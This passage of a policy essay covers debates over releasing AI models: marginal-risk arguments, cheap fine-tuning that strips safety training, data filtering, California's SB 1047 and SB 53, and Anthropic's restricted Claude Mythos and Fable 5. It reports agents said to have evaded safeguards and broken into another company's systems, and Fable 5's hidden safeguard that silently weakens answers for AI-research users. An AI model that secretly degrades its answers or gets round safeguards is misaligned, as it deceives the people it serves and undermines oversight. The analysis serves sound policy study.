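The fourth step is the hardest, partly because people combine the stages of an attack in different ways. 1a3orn argued that if knowledge is only 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove only 0.1% of it. But an attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the chances multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a beginner has a 20% chance of making a sound plan and a 1% chance of then carrying it out. The overall chance is 0.2%. If a model raises the first figure to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.8%, four times as much, although the practical stage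 is as hard as before. If the practical stage had a 50% chance of success, the same help would raise the total from 10% to 40%. The critic is right that a hard practical stage keeps the absolute danger small, and the biosecurity researchers are right that it doesn't cancel the help. (The sum assumes that the two stages are independent. If the people who need help with planning are also hopeless at the bench, the gain is smaller.)

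How much an open model adds also depends on what it is compared with. A capable open model now adds a good deal to what a search engine provides, but it may add much less to what a closed model provides, since 89.6% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Evidence that closed models give out such information raises concern about AI in general, but it weakens the particular case against releasing weights. That case grows stronger if developers improve the safeguards on closed models, because modified open models would then be the easiest way around them.

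The baseline for comparison also changes with every release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. A developer can nearly always say that its new model adds little to what is already available, as OpenAI did with the last version of GPT-2. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) objects that comparing models at release misses what people do with them afterwards. It adds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

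The framework can also count against release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people and found that open image generators posed a considerable marginal risk, with no good defence. They also said that the framework cannot settle a decision alone, since it leaves out the benefits of openness and unforeseen dangers. Some of them worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that release open models. A sceptic could bring that up, as 1a3orn brought up Open Philanthropy, but their questions are good regardless of their affiliations.

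### Findings that outsiders cannot check

Gopal and colleagues ended their paper with an "information hazard policy". They had chosen the published answers to avoid spreading dangerous information, left out the detailed conversations and blacked out the items on the checklist. People with a legitimate interest could ask for more, and the team would decide case by case. This was a sensible precaution, since a full record would have been close to a manual. But readers could not tell whether the model's answers were correct, or whether an item on the checklist was a real obstacle or something anyone would guess.

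The team had further trained the modified model on published virology papers, and critics objected that any dangerous knowledge might have come from those. In the revised version of the paper, the team said that the extra training had made no appreciable difference. 1a3orn noted that the paper reported no experiment to support this. Readers could not judge for themselves because they did not have the conversations with the model.

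Anthropic's early evidence was even harder to assess. Its experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning its models, and the company concluded that models without safeguards could let a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone. It did not say how large the effect was, beyond "likely small today", or whether the experts had spent comparable time searching the web. Anthropic may well have been right, and later trials point toward the same conclusion, but legislators in 2023 had to rely on the company's own account.

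A SecureBio employee asked critics to bear in mind that people in this field have often formed their views partly on evidence they consider too dangerous to share. The employee also admitted that the weakness of this position is that nobody else can correct someone who has misread a secret example. 1a3orn replied that an organisation which wants laws passed based on secret information must be beyond criticism in everything it does show. It should say in advance what would change its mind, and should pay informed opponents to work with it. This standard is demanding but fair when the conclusion would restrict other people, as it later would in the fights over California's SB 1047 in 2024 and over open-weight models in 2026.

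The laboratory trial came closer to meeting it. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the work began, and assessors did not know which participants had used a model. A specialist advisory board considered the risks of publishing and approved it. The conversations were not public, but other researchers could analyse them, and their analysis changed the interpretation of the most important result. However, these researchers were from SecureBio, whose staff had also helped with the 2023 exercise and the study of computer tasks. They were already worried, and a sceptic might have found different errors in the same files.

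Secrecy also affects evidence about real misuse. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons work. Outsiders depend on Anthropic's account of what the scientists were doing. Anthropic could block them because it runs the model, but it would not have seen their work if they had used a downloaded model. The lack of reported cases involving open models is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

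### Taking the knowledge out before release

Developers may be able to release a model's weights without releasing dangerous knowledge if they filter dangerous texts out of the data before training starts, so that the model never learns them. Safety training mostly leaves such knowledge in the model and teaches it to refuse to use it, which is why $200 of further training could undo the safety training.

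For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with texts related to biological threats and some with those texts filtered out. The filtered models did poorly on questions about such threats but matched the others on unrelated subjects. The team then trained the filtered models further, as a malicious user would, for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply to already trained models.

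This is a great improvement on safeguards that can be removed in two days, and it lets other researchers keep the weights. But it would not stop a patient attacker with a good collection of texts. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, and many people now use models that can search the web. The models tested were small, and a much larger one might work out some of the filtered material from the ordinary biology that remained.

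Filtering training data appears to work less well for models trained on genetic and protein sequences than for those trained on text. Developers of such models have left out data on dangerous pathogens, but Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that the models may still retain harmful knowledge and that common techniques can recover it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends selecting training data carefully for open-weight models, but also recommends that testers assume someone will retrain the model maliciously.

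Filtering also requires some secrecy. A developer who published the exact list of removed texts would give readers a guide to the most dangerous ones, which is the attention hazard Bostrom described. If the list stays secret, outsiders have to trust that the filter removed what it should and kept useful medical texts. They can at least test the finished model, which nobody outside could do with the conversations from 2023.

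## Academics for and against California's SB 1047 in 2024

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes involving the largest AI models. In earlier disputes, whoever had built a model or made a discovery decided whether to release it, but under this bill a developer could have broken the law by releasing a model. Prominent professors wrote publicly for and against the bill, and they disagreed partly about what it said.

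### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in late August, covered a model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and spent more than $100 million to train it. The bill was therefore about future models, since the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis for legislators.

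The bill required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. The developer had to publish the protocol but could black out parts to protect public safety or trade secrets. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent this. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, and it planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for academic researchers.

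Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, a simple test of marginal risk. Information available from other covered models did not qualify for this exclusion, so a developer could not defend a release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model.

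### The provisions that worried open-model researchers

Critics called the shutdown duty a "kill switch". Before June, it covered every copy and modified version on computers that the developer or a computing cluster held or controlled. It had an exception for models shared under a general licence, but the wording was confusing. Developers of open-weight models feared they would have to build an off switch into files that strangers had downloaded. The committee rewrote the duty to let developers put the switch in their own hardware and to exclude modified versions outside their control. The final text also limited the duty to copies of the original model that the developer controlled.

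One shutdown requirement could still have applied to other people's copies of a model. A company renting out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to be able to switch off anything the customer ran on it, including a downloaded model. This would hardly ever have affected a university, because the bill defined a computing cluster as having a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵.

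Responsibility for modified versions was a harder problem. Developers had to consider what people might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a copy until somebody fine-tuned it (trained it further) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which made it a new model and the fine-tuner's responsibility.

The committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe through so much further training. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million in the original training, could begin to change a model's behaviour. The cheap removal of Llama 2's safeguards had shown that a developer that released the weights of a dangerous model could not rely on having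 trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

The final text added that responsibility passed to someone else only if their fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10²⁵ cost $30 million, so students and small companies were far below the limit. However, the definition of a modified version was poorly drafted. Read literally, it included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out nearly all of them. This was probably a mistake, and developers still had to describe how they tested for the risks of later modification.

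The bill's legal standard also changed, from "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk to "reasonable care" to avoid posing one. A developer can take reasonable care and still fail to prevent a disaster. The state's Attorney General could seek a fine only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but could ask a court to order a developer to comply before any harm occurred.

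Wiener made his biggest changes to the bill on 15 August, after most of the academics' letters. The table compares the version that left committee in June with the one that passed.

| Provision | June committee text | Text passed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The model, and modified versions the developer controls | Only models and versions the developer controls |
| When a fine-tuned copy becomes a new model | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million |
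| Legal standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% of the cost of computing power for training |
| Audit | Certificate required before release, from 2028 | Annual audit, from 2026 |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | An existing state agency and a nine-member board |

The amendments also dropped the threat of perjury prosecution for false statements to the state. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI*, a newsletter post by an opponent, complained that the Frontier Model Division had disappeared in name only. This is partly right, because from 2027 an agency could still change the computing thresholds with the approval of a nine-member board. But it could not lower the $100 million minimum, and the board would include two academics and someone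 from the open-source community.

### The academic case against the bill

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-director of the university's Human-Centered AI Institute, published the most influential academic criticism on 6 August. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that developers cannot predict every use of a model and that holding the original developer liable for misuse would make developers defensive. She thought programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody else could switch off. Academics would suffer most, she wrote, because their students learn by studying open-weight models and already have far less data and computing power than companies. She also objected that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

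Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses signed a joint statement, along with postdoctoral researchers and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the state's main business lobby, quoted it approvingly. The signatories predicted that under the bill companies would release fewer open models and research would suffer. They called AI risk forecasting and capability assessment "unscientific", and thought the bill's exemptions protected open-weight models only in the near term.

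That last objection is stronger than it looks. The exemption for smaller models would have let academics keep using the models they had in 2024, but research on interpretability or safety can become outdated if it uses models far behind the best ones. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* conceded that the bill would ban no existing open-source model but predicted a gradual "phasing out" of open models near the frontier. The $100 million minimum would have softened this effect, since the same money buys more computing power every year.

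Several professors added comments when they signed *Open Letter*, an appeal to Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Joseph Gonzalez of UC Berkeley wrote that the bill would kill the open-source development on which AI research depends, including research on safety. Surya Ganguli of Stanford wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead of making people afraid to release models. William Wang of UC Santa Barbara warned that the bill would divert resources from teaching, but did not explain how. The bill's only major project for universities was CalCompute, which could not begin until the Legislature funded it.

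Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019, also signed. By then he was a doctoral candidate at Cornell, and he told the governor that he had helped create the open-source language model ecosystem.

### The academic case for it

The day after Li's essay, four professors wrote to the governor and legislative leaders in support of the bill. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley had co-written the field's standard textbook. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, had founded Creative Commons, which provides free licences for sharing creative work.

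Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. They thought some catastrophic risks might emerge within years and that companies under competitive pressure could not be trusted to keep voluntary promises. They especially welcomed the bill's protection for whistleblowers. They considered the burden small because the bill applied only to very expensive models, large developers had already promised to do much of what it required, and the rules in Europe and China were stricter.

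The bill's academic supporters also argued that if the risks were really science fiction, companies should not mind being responsible for preventing them. This is their weakest argument, because even the developer of a harmless model would have to pay auditors and lawyers, and might withhold the model if it could not predict how a court would interpret "unreasonable risk". Their better reason for acting early was that nobody can recall a model's released weights after discovering that it is dangerous.

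Lessig valued open sharing and still supported the bill. He argued that it would make open models safer, and so more attractive to developers who build on them.

### Checking the claims against the text

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded an AI company, answered Li in an open letter. He thought much of her essay did not match the bill. The table compares claims from both sides with the text that passed.

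| Claim | Made by | What the final text provided |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would have to predict every use | Li | They had to take reasonable care over critical harms only |
| People could switch off models that others had downloaded | Li | Developers had no such duty; operators of very large clusters did |
| The bill would punish beginners | Li | Only if they spent over $100 million on training, or $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model |
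| Universities would be covered if they had more money | Li | Correct for any university that trained a large enough model |
| The bill did not deal with bias or deepfakes | Li | Correct |
| Developers would not need a government permit | Bengio and colleagues | Correct, but the bill banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk |
| The bill relied on companies' own risk assessments | Bengio and colleagues | Partly, since auditors and courts could also examine them |

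Li's errors were not all due to reading an earlier draft. The committee had rewritten the shutdown duty in June, and Marcus already understood in August that the duty did not apply to open models outside the original developer's control. CalChamber was also out of date when it told its readers on 9 August that developers must make a "positive safety determination" before training. The committee had voted to replace that mechanism two months earlier.

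Marcus was right that companies able to spend $100 million are not "little tech", but he did not answer Li's best argument. Although academics would rarely have had duties under the bill, they depended on companies that would. Meta earned no licence fees from most people who downloaded its models, yet it would have remained responsible for what they did with cheaply modified copies. It could have avoided that risk by keeping its weights private, and students and researchers would then have lost access to them.

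How much this matters depends on which models companies would have withheld. The bill was meant to stop the release of models that made it much easier to kill thousands of people. The harm to research would have come from safe models that companies kept private out of legal caution. Neither Li nor Marcus estimated how many there would be, and the vagueness of "reasonable care" made this hard to predict. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out in the veto letter that companies might protect themselves by copying one another's safety practices, even if better ones were available. The bill did require courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of its competitors, though the comparison would not have been conclusive.

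### Companies, investors and professors

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes opposition from Meta, Google, and the start-up investor Y Combinator, which was joined by more than 130 founders. Their letters focused on innovation and California's economy, while the academics were mainly concerned with access to models. Mozilla, which had defended open models before the British summit in 2023, joined the open-model groups Hugging Face and EleutherAI in a letter of concern on 8 August. In that letter, Mozilla argued that openness is one of the clearest ways to reduce AI's risks.

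People from all these groups signed the veto letter. Its list had 228 entries, at least four of them duplicates. Only ten signatories gave a faculty post as their title, and most of the others were founders, investors, engineers or staff of policy groups. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what academics thought, though that doesn't weaken the professors' arguments.

Institutional membership is even poorer evidence of academics' views. The AI Alliance, a coalition launched by IBM and Meta, opposed the bill, and its founding members and collaborators included UC Berkeley and Cornell. Yet Berkeley professors disagreed about the bill. Russell supported it, while Gonzalez, Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia asked the governor to veto it.

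Some academic opponents had a financial interest in the outcome. Stoica and Zaharia had co-founded Databricks, which released its own open models. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University but was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Li's byline gave no company affiliation, although she had co-founded World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill.

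Supporters had interests too, though less often commercial ones. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and Open Philanthropy had funded both the centre and Russell's institute at Berkeley. Researchers who work on preventing AI catastrophe gain money and influence when legislators take the risk seriously. All these ties are reasons to compare people's claims with the bill itself, as Marcus did, but they do not show who was right.

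The companies were also divided. Anthropic's chief executive wrote after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported it. Many of them were publicly disagreeing with their own employer, so commercial self-interest is unlikely to explain their support.

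### Did most AI scientists oppose the bill?

The lists of names do not support LeCun's claim that the overwhelming majority of AI scientists opposed SB 1047. According to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, the bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers among its supporters, while ten faculty members signed the veto letter. More opponents, many of them students, signed the University of California statement, and other academics, such as Andrew Ng of Stanford, objected separately.

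These letters also don't show that most AI scientists supported the bill, because people chose whether to sign and campaigners chose whom to ask. A list of 70 names is almost no evidence of the field's views, given that the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers contacted more than 3,000 people from only two conferences. Most who answered that survey wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, but somebody can want this and still dislike a particular law.

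The polls about SB 1047 surveyed the public, and their results depended heavily on the wording. In a poll for the Center for AI Safety, 77% of Californians supported a proposal requiring companies to test their models for safety risks. The Chamber of Commerce found only 28% support after telling people that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". A fair test of LeCun's claim would have asked a random sample of AI researchers about the bill's final text. Without such a survey, the evidence shows that academics were divided, but not how many were on each side.

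### The veto

Trade and policy groups continued to oppose the bill after it was amended. On 27 August, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, they called the harms entirely theoretical because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. The lack of past casualties is weak evidence about the risks of models larger than any in existence.

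Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. Li had also called the threshold arbitrary, but Newsom's reasoning otherwise differed from that of the academic opponents, who feared that the bill would restrict too many open models. His argument implies that the bill might have left out some dangerous models.

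He promised to work with outside experts, including Li. She co-led a working group on frontier models, whose final report came out in 2025. The California State Senate quoted the report as finding that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks and of possible loss of control had grown, even since the group's draft that March.

### SB 53 and the turn to disclosure

Wiener used the report to draft a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026. According to the Daily Bruin (2026), the law requires large developers to write and publish their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up CalCompute. It still uses a computing threshold, despite the governor's earlier objection to judging models by size.

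The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill set no particular standards. Developers must say whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each model they release and tell the state about critical incidents.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
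|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Must meet the bill's standard of care | Developer chooses its own standards and publishes them |
| Release of a very risky model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Not banned |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |

SB 53 therefore removed what open-model researchers had objected to most. A company can release its weights without having to convince a court that the risk was reasonable, and academics learn about safety testing that companies might otherwise keep private. SB 53 fits the norms of academic machine learning much better than SB 1047 did. But a developer could in principle comply by reporting that a model was dangerous and then releasing it anyway, and this law would give outsiders no power to prevent the release.

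The most direct evidence that academics had become more willing to accept regulation concerns a different bill, state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which proposed voluntary independent testing of AI systems. The California State Senate's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported in 2025 that milder proposals were attracting support from people who had opposed SB 1047. In *Open Letter*, published by Fathom, a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 813, a group of AI scholars called the bill's approach novel and promising. Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026.

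The gentler terms probably explain much of the change, but the evidence about risk had also grown stronger since 2024, and some former opponents may have become more worried. Wiener later asked for more than disclosure. In September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face's systems, his office published a call from legislators in several states for AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. The legislators also wanted independent verification of any agreement to slow down, according to the California State Senate release.

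## Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos and Fable 5 in 2026

In April 2026, three months after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic decided on its own authority that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for the public. The general-purpose language model had turned out to be exceptionally good at breaking into software, and Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to it for cyber defence. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the successor model, and at first secretly made it less useful to people building advanced AI. Many of those who wanted more evidence in April accepted that Anthropic meant well, but in June some of the company's usual allies joined the protest.

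### What Anthropic withheld in April

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software before criminals had similar tools. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The terms of this structured access allowed the partners to use the model only for cybersecurity.

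The company supported its decision with examples of what Mythos Preview could do. The model had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that people had missed for 27 years. It had also found one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, where an automated testing tool had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, compared with two in several hundred attempts by Anthropic's previous best model. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* adds that the test covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, and that most of the successful attacks relied on two flaws that Mozilla has since fixed.

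Anthropic could not publish most of its other evidence. 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so a full list would have been a data hazard in Bostrom's sense. This secrecy was temporary, because by the software industry's convention the finder of a flaw publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a repair becomes available. MIRI had set no deadline for publishing its private research.

Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for a limited release. Understanding AI notes that the company was short of computing power and that Mythos Preview was expensive to run, at five times the price of its predecessor. Competitors also learn less from a restricted model, although Google and Microsoft were both in the programme. The decision to withhold the model is therefore weak evidence of the danger, though none of this shows that the danger was invented.

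### What the critics wanted to see

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing security tools or said how often it raised false alarms. In *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, published by AI Now, she argued that withholding the model even from independent evaluators helped the company's image and kept experts from checking its claims.

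The security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar but gentler complaint in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*. He thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but had shown the public "a highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity rating for 89% of a sample of 198 flaws. That figure did not show how many worthless reports the model had also produced. A tool that raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them, which makes it less useful to both defenders and attackers.

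Schneier also worried about who had access. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as the big browsers and operating systems, and the companies in the programme were the ones that make this software. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems resemble the training data less, and Anthropic's engineers know less about them. An attacker who understood one of these systems could supply the missing expertise. Schneier therefore wanted funded access for academics and specialists, independent audits, and compulsory publication of overall performance figures, but he did not ask Anthropic to release the model to everyone.

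### Could smaller models do the same?

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested whether cheap models could find the flaws that Anthropic had advertised. His company, AISLE, gave eight small or inexpensive models the faulty code from a third example, in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight spotted the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, but one small open-weight model explained it completely. Fort concluded that the system around a model, including the security expertise built into it, matters more than the model itself. AISLE had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it builds such systems, but it published the models' full answers.

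The experiment left out the most laborious part of the work, searching whole programs for flaws. Mythos Preview had done that search, while AISLE's models received the relevant code. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, stresses that they also received hints about what to look for. Fort acknowledged that he had not shown that small models could find and exploit such flaws on their own.

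After a reader asked whether the models could tell when the flaw had been fixed, AISLE gave six of them the corrected FreeBSD code three times each. They recognised it as safe in only 6 of the 18 trials, and one model accounted for half of those. The replication supports the claim that smaller models can recognise a serious flaw when shown it, but it also illustrates why Khlaaf and Schneier were asking about false alarms.

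### What the later evidence showed

Anthropic supplied part of the missing figure on 22 May. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the rating. If the rest are similar, about 3,870 of the 6,202 are high or critical.

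So the model does not raise an excessive number of false alarms, but it often rates flaws as more severe than they are. Readers could not have guessed this from the 89% agreement on severity in April, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The update still lacked the comparison with older tools that Khlaaf had asked for.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners, so they could informally compare Mythos Preview with them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools had.

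The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided the most independent evidence. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed the attack. The network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second network that no model had completed before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 3 of 10 attempts.

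In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI brought together this and other public evidence. It distinguished finding a flaw from building an attack that exploits it. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure attack-building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), compared with three months for GPT-5.5 (1 to 5).

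Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given defenders up to $100 million of computing to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of them with the same budget.

The model was therefore a large advance in building attacks, as Anthropic said, but the critics were right to doubt that it was an equally large advance in finding flaws. In a later post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier went further and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. That claim goes beyond the evidence, which has not settled the question. The skill a model requires of its user could also matter. In The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by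 Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), one practitioner said that Mythos finds more with a simpler request than earlier models did. This would help the attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who can use a capability but not create it.

### A stronger case than GPT-2's

Jack Clark, who had explained the staged release of GPT-2 for OpenAI in 2019, was a co-founder of Anthropic by 2026. Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had then. OpenAI had samples of fluent text and a list of possible harms, while Anthropic had flaws that software makers could confirm and repair, and a government institute tested the model within days. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI and often criticizes its developers, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention, but that he expected the caution was justified this time.

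Delaying public access could also achieve more than it could with GPT-2, because developers can fix software flaws, unlike the weaknesses that GPT-2 might have exploited. Each month of delay could leave attackers with fewer targets, provided that people used the time to make the fixes.

Large companies were able to fix the flaws the model found. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Volunteers who maintain free software could not keep up, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. By 22 May the company had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Five months into the project, VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, because people had to check each one first. The model had made flaws easier to find but not to fix, and withholding it gave these volunteers less protection than the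 number of discoveries suggests.

The time available was also short. In July, AISI reported that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, was comparable on some hacking tasks to a Claude model released five months before it, though it did not predict when open models would match Mythos Preview. Anthropic itself waited only two months before releasing a model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June. On 22 May, it had said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. When it released Fable 5, it said that its new safeguards were now good enough.

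### How Fable 5's hidden safeguard worked

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners and released Fable 5 to everyone else with added safeguards. The safeguards relied on classifiers, separate AI systems that checked whether a request involved a restricted subject. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train another model on Claude's answers, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

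Anthropic treated a fourth subject differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a passage from the original system card about requests "targeting frontier LLM development". It gives as examples the building of pretraining pipelines, systems for training across many computers, and specialised chips for machine learning. For these requests, the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 itself would answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by methods such as these:

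- Prompt modification means changing the request before the model processes it.
- Steering vectors push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction by activation addition, the technique from interpretability research.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra weights, which a company can use for some requests and leave out for others.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The average understates the effect on those few customers, who would have had no visible sign of it. If they were 0.1% of all organisations and each made an average number of requests, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of their answers. If they made ten times the average number, it would have weakened 3%. Either way, a group that trained language models would have encountered the safeguard regularly.

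The method was also hard to control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5 and what the company called apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase these signs.

### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic gave separate reasons for restricting the model and for hiding the restriction. It said it restricted the model because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. This is the concern about capabilities spillover, applied to a product instead of a paper. The company admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was. It added that its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing this through the model would stop "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

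Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the protests, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. When a model visibly refuses a request, users know to reword it and try again, so a visible safeguard has to withstand many attempts and takes time to build. With a hidden safeguard, users receive a mediocre answer and don't know that rewording the request might help. Anthropic could therefore aim a hidden safeguard at a narrower set of requests, with very few mistakes, and release the model sooner.

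This reasoning is sound as engineering, but the safeguard worked only because users trusted the answers. A rival with something to hide would probably compare Fable 5 with other models, especially since the system card had announced the interference, while an honest academic would be less likely to check.

### Allies and critics object

The protests began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, even if the filters were annoying. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told "categorically misaligned AI", and asked why the company had not used a visible classifier for AI research too. He suspected from this inconsistency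 that Anthropic was protecting its market position.

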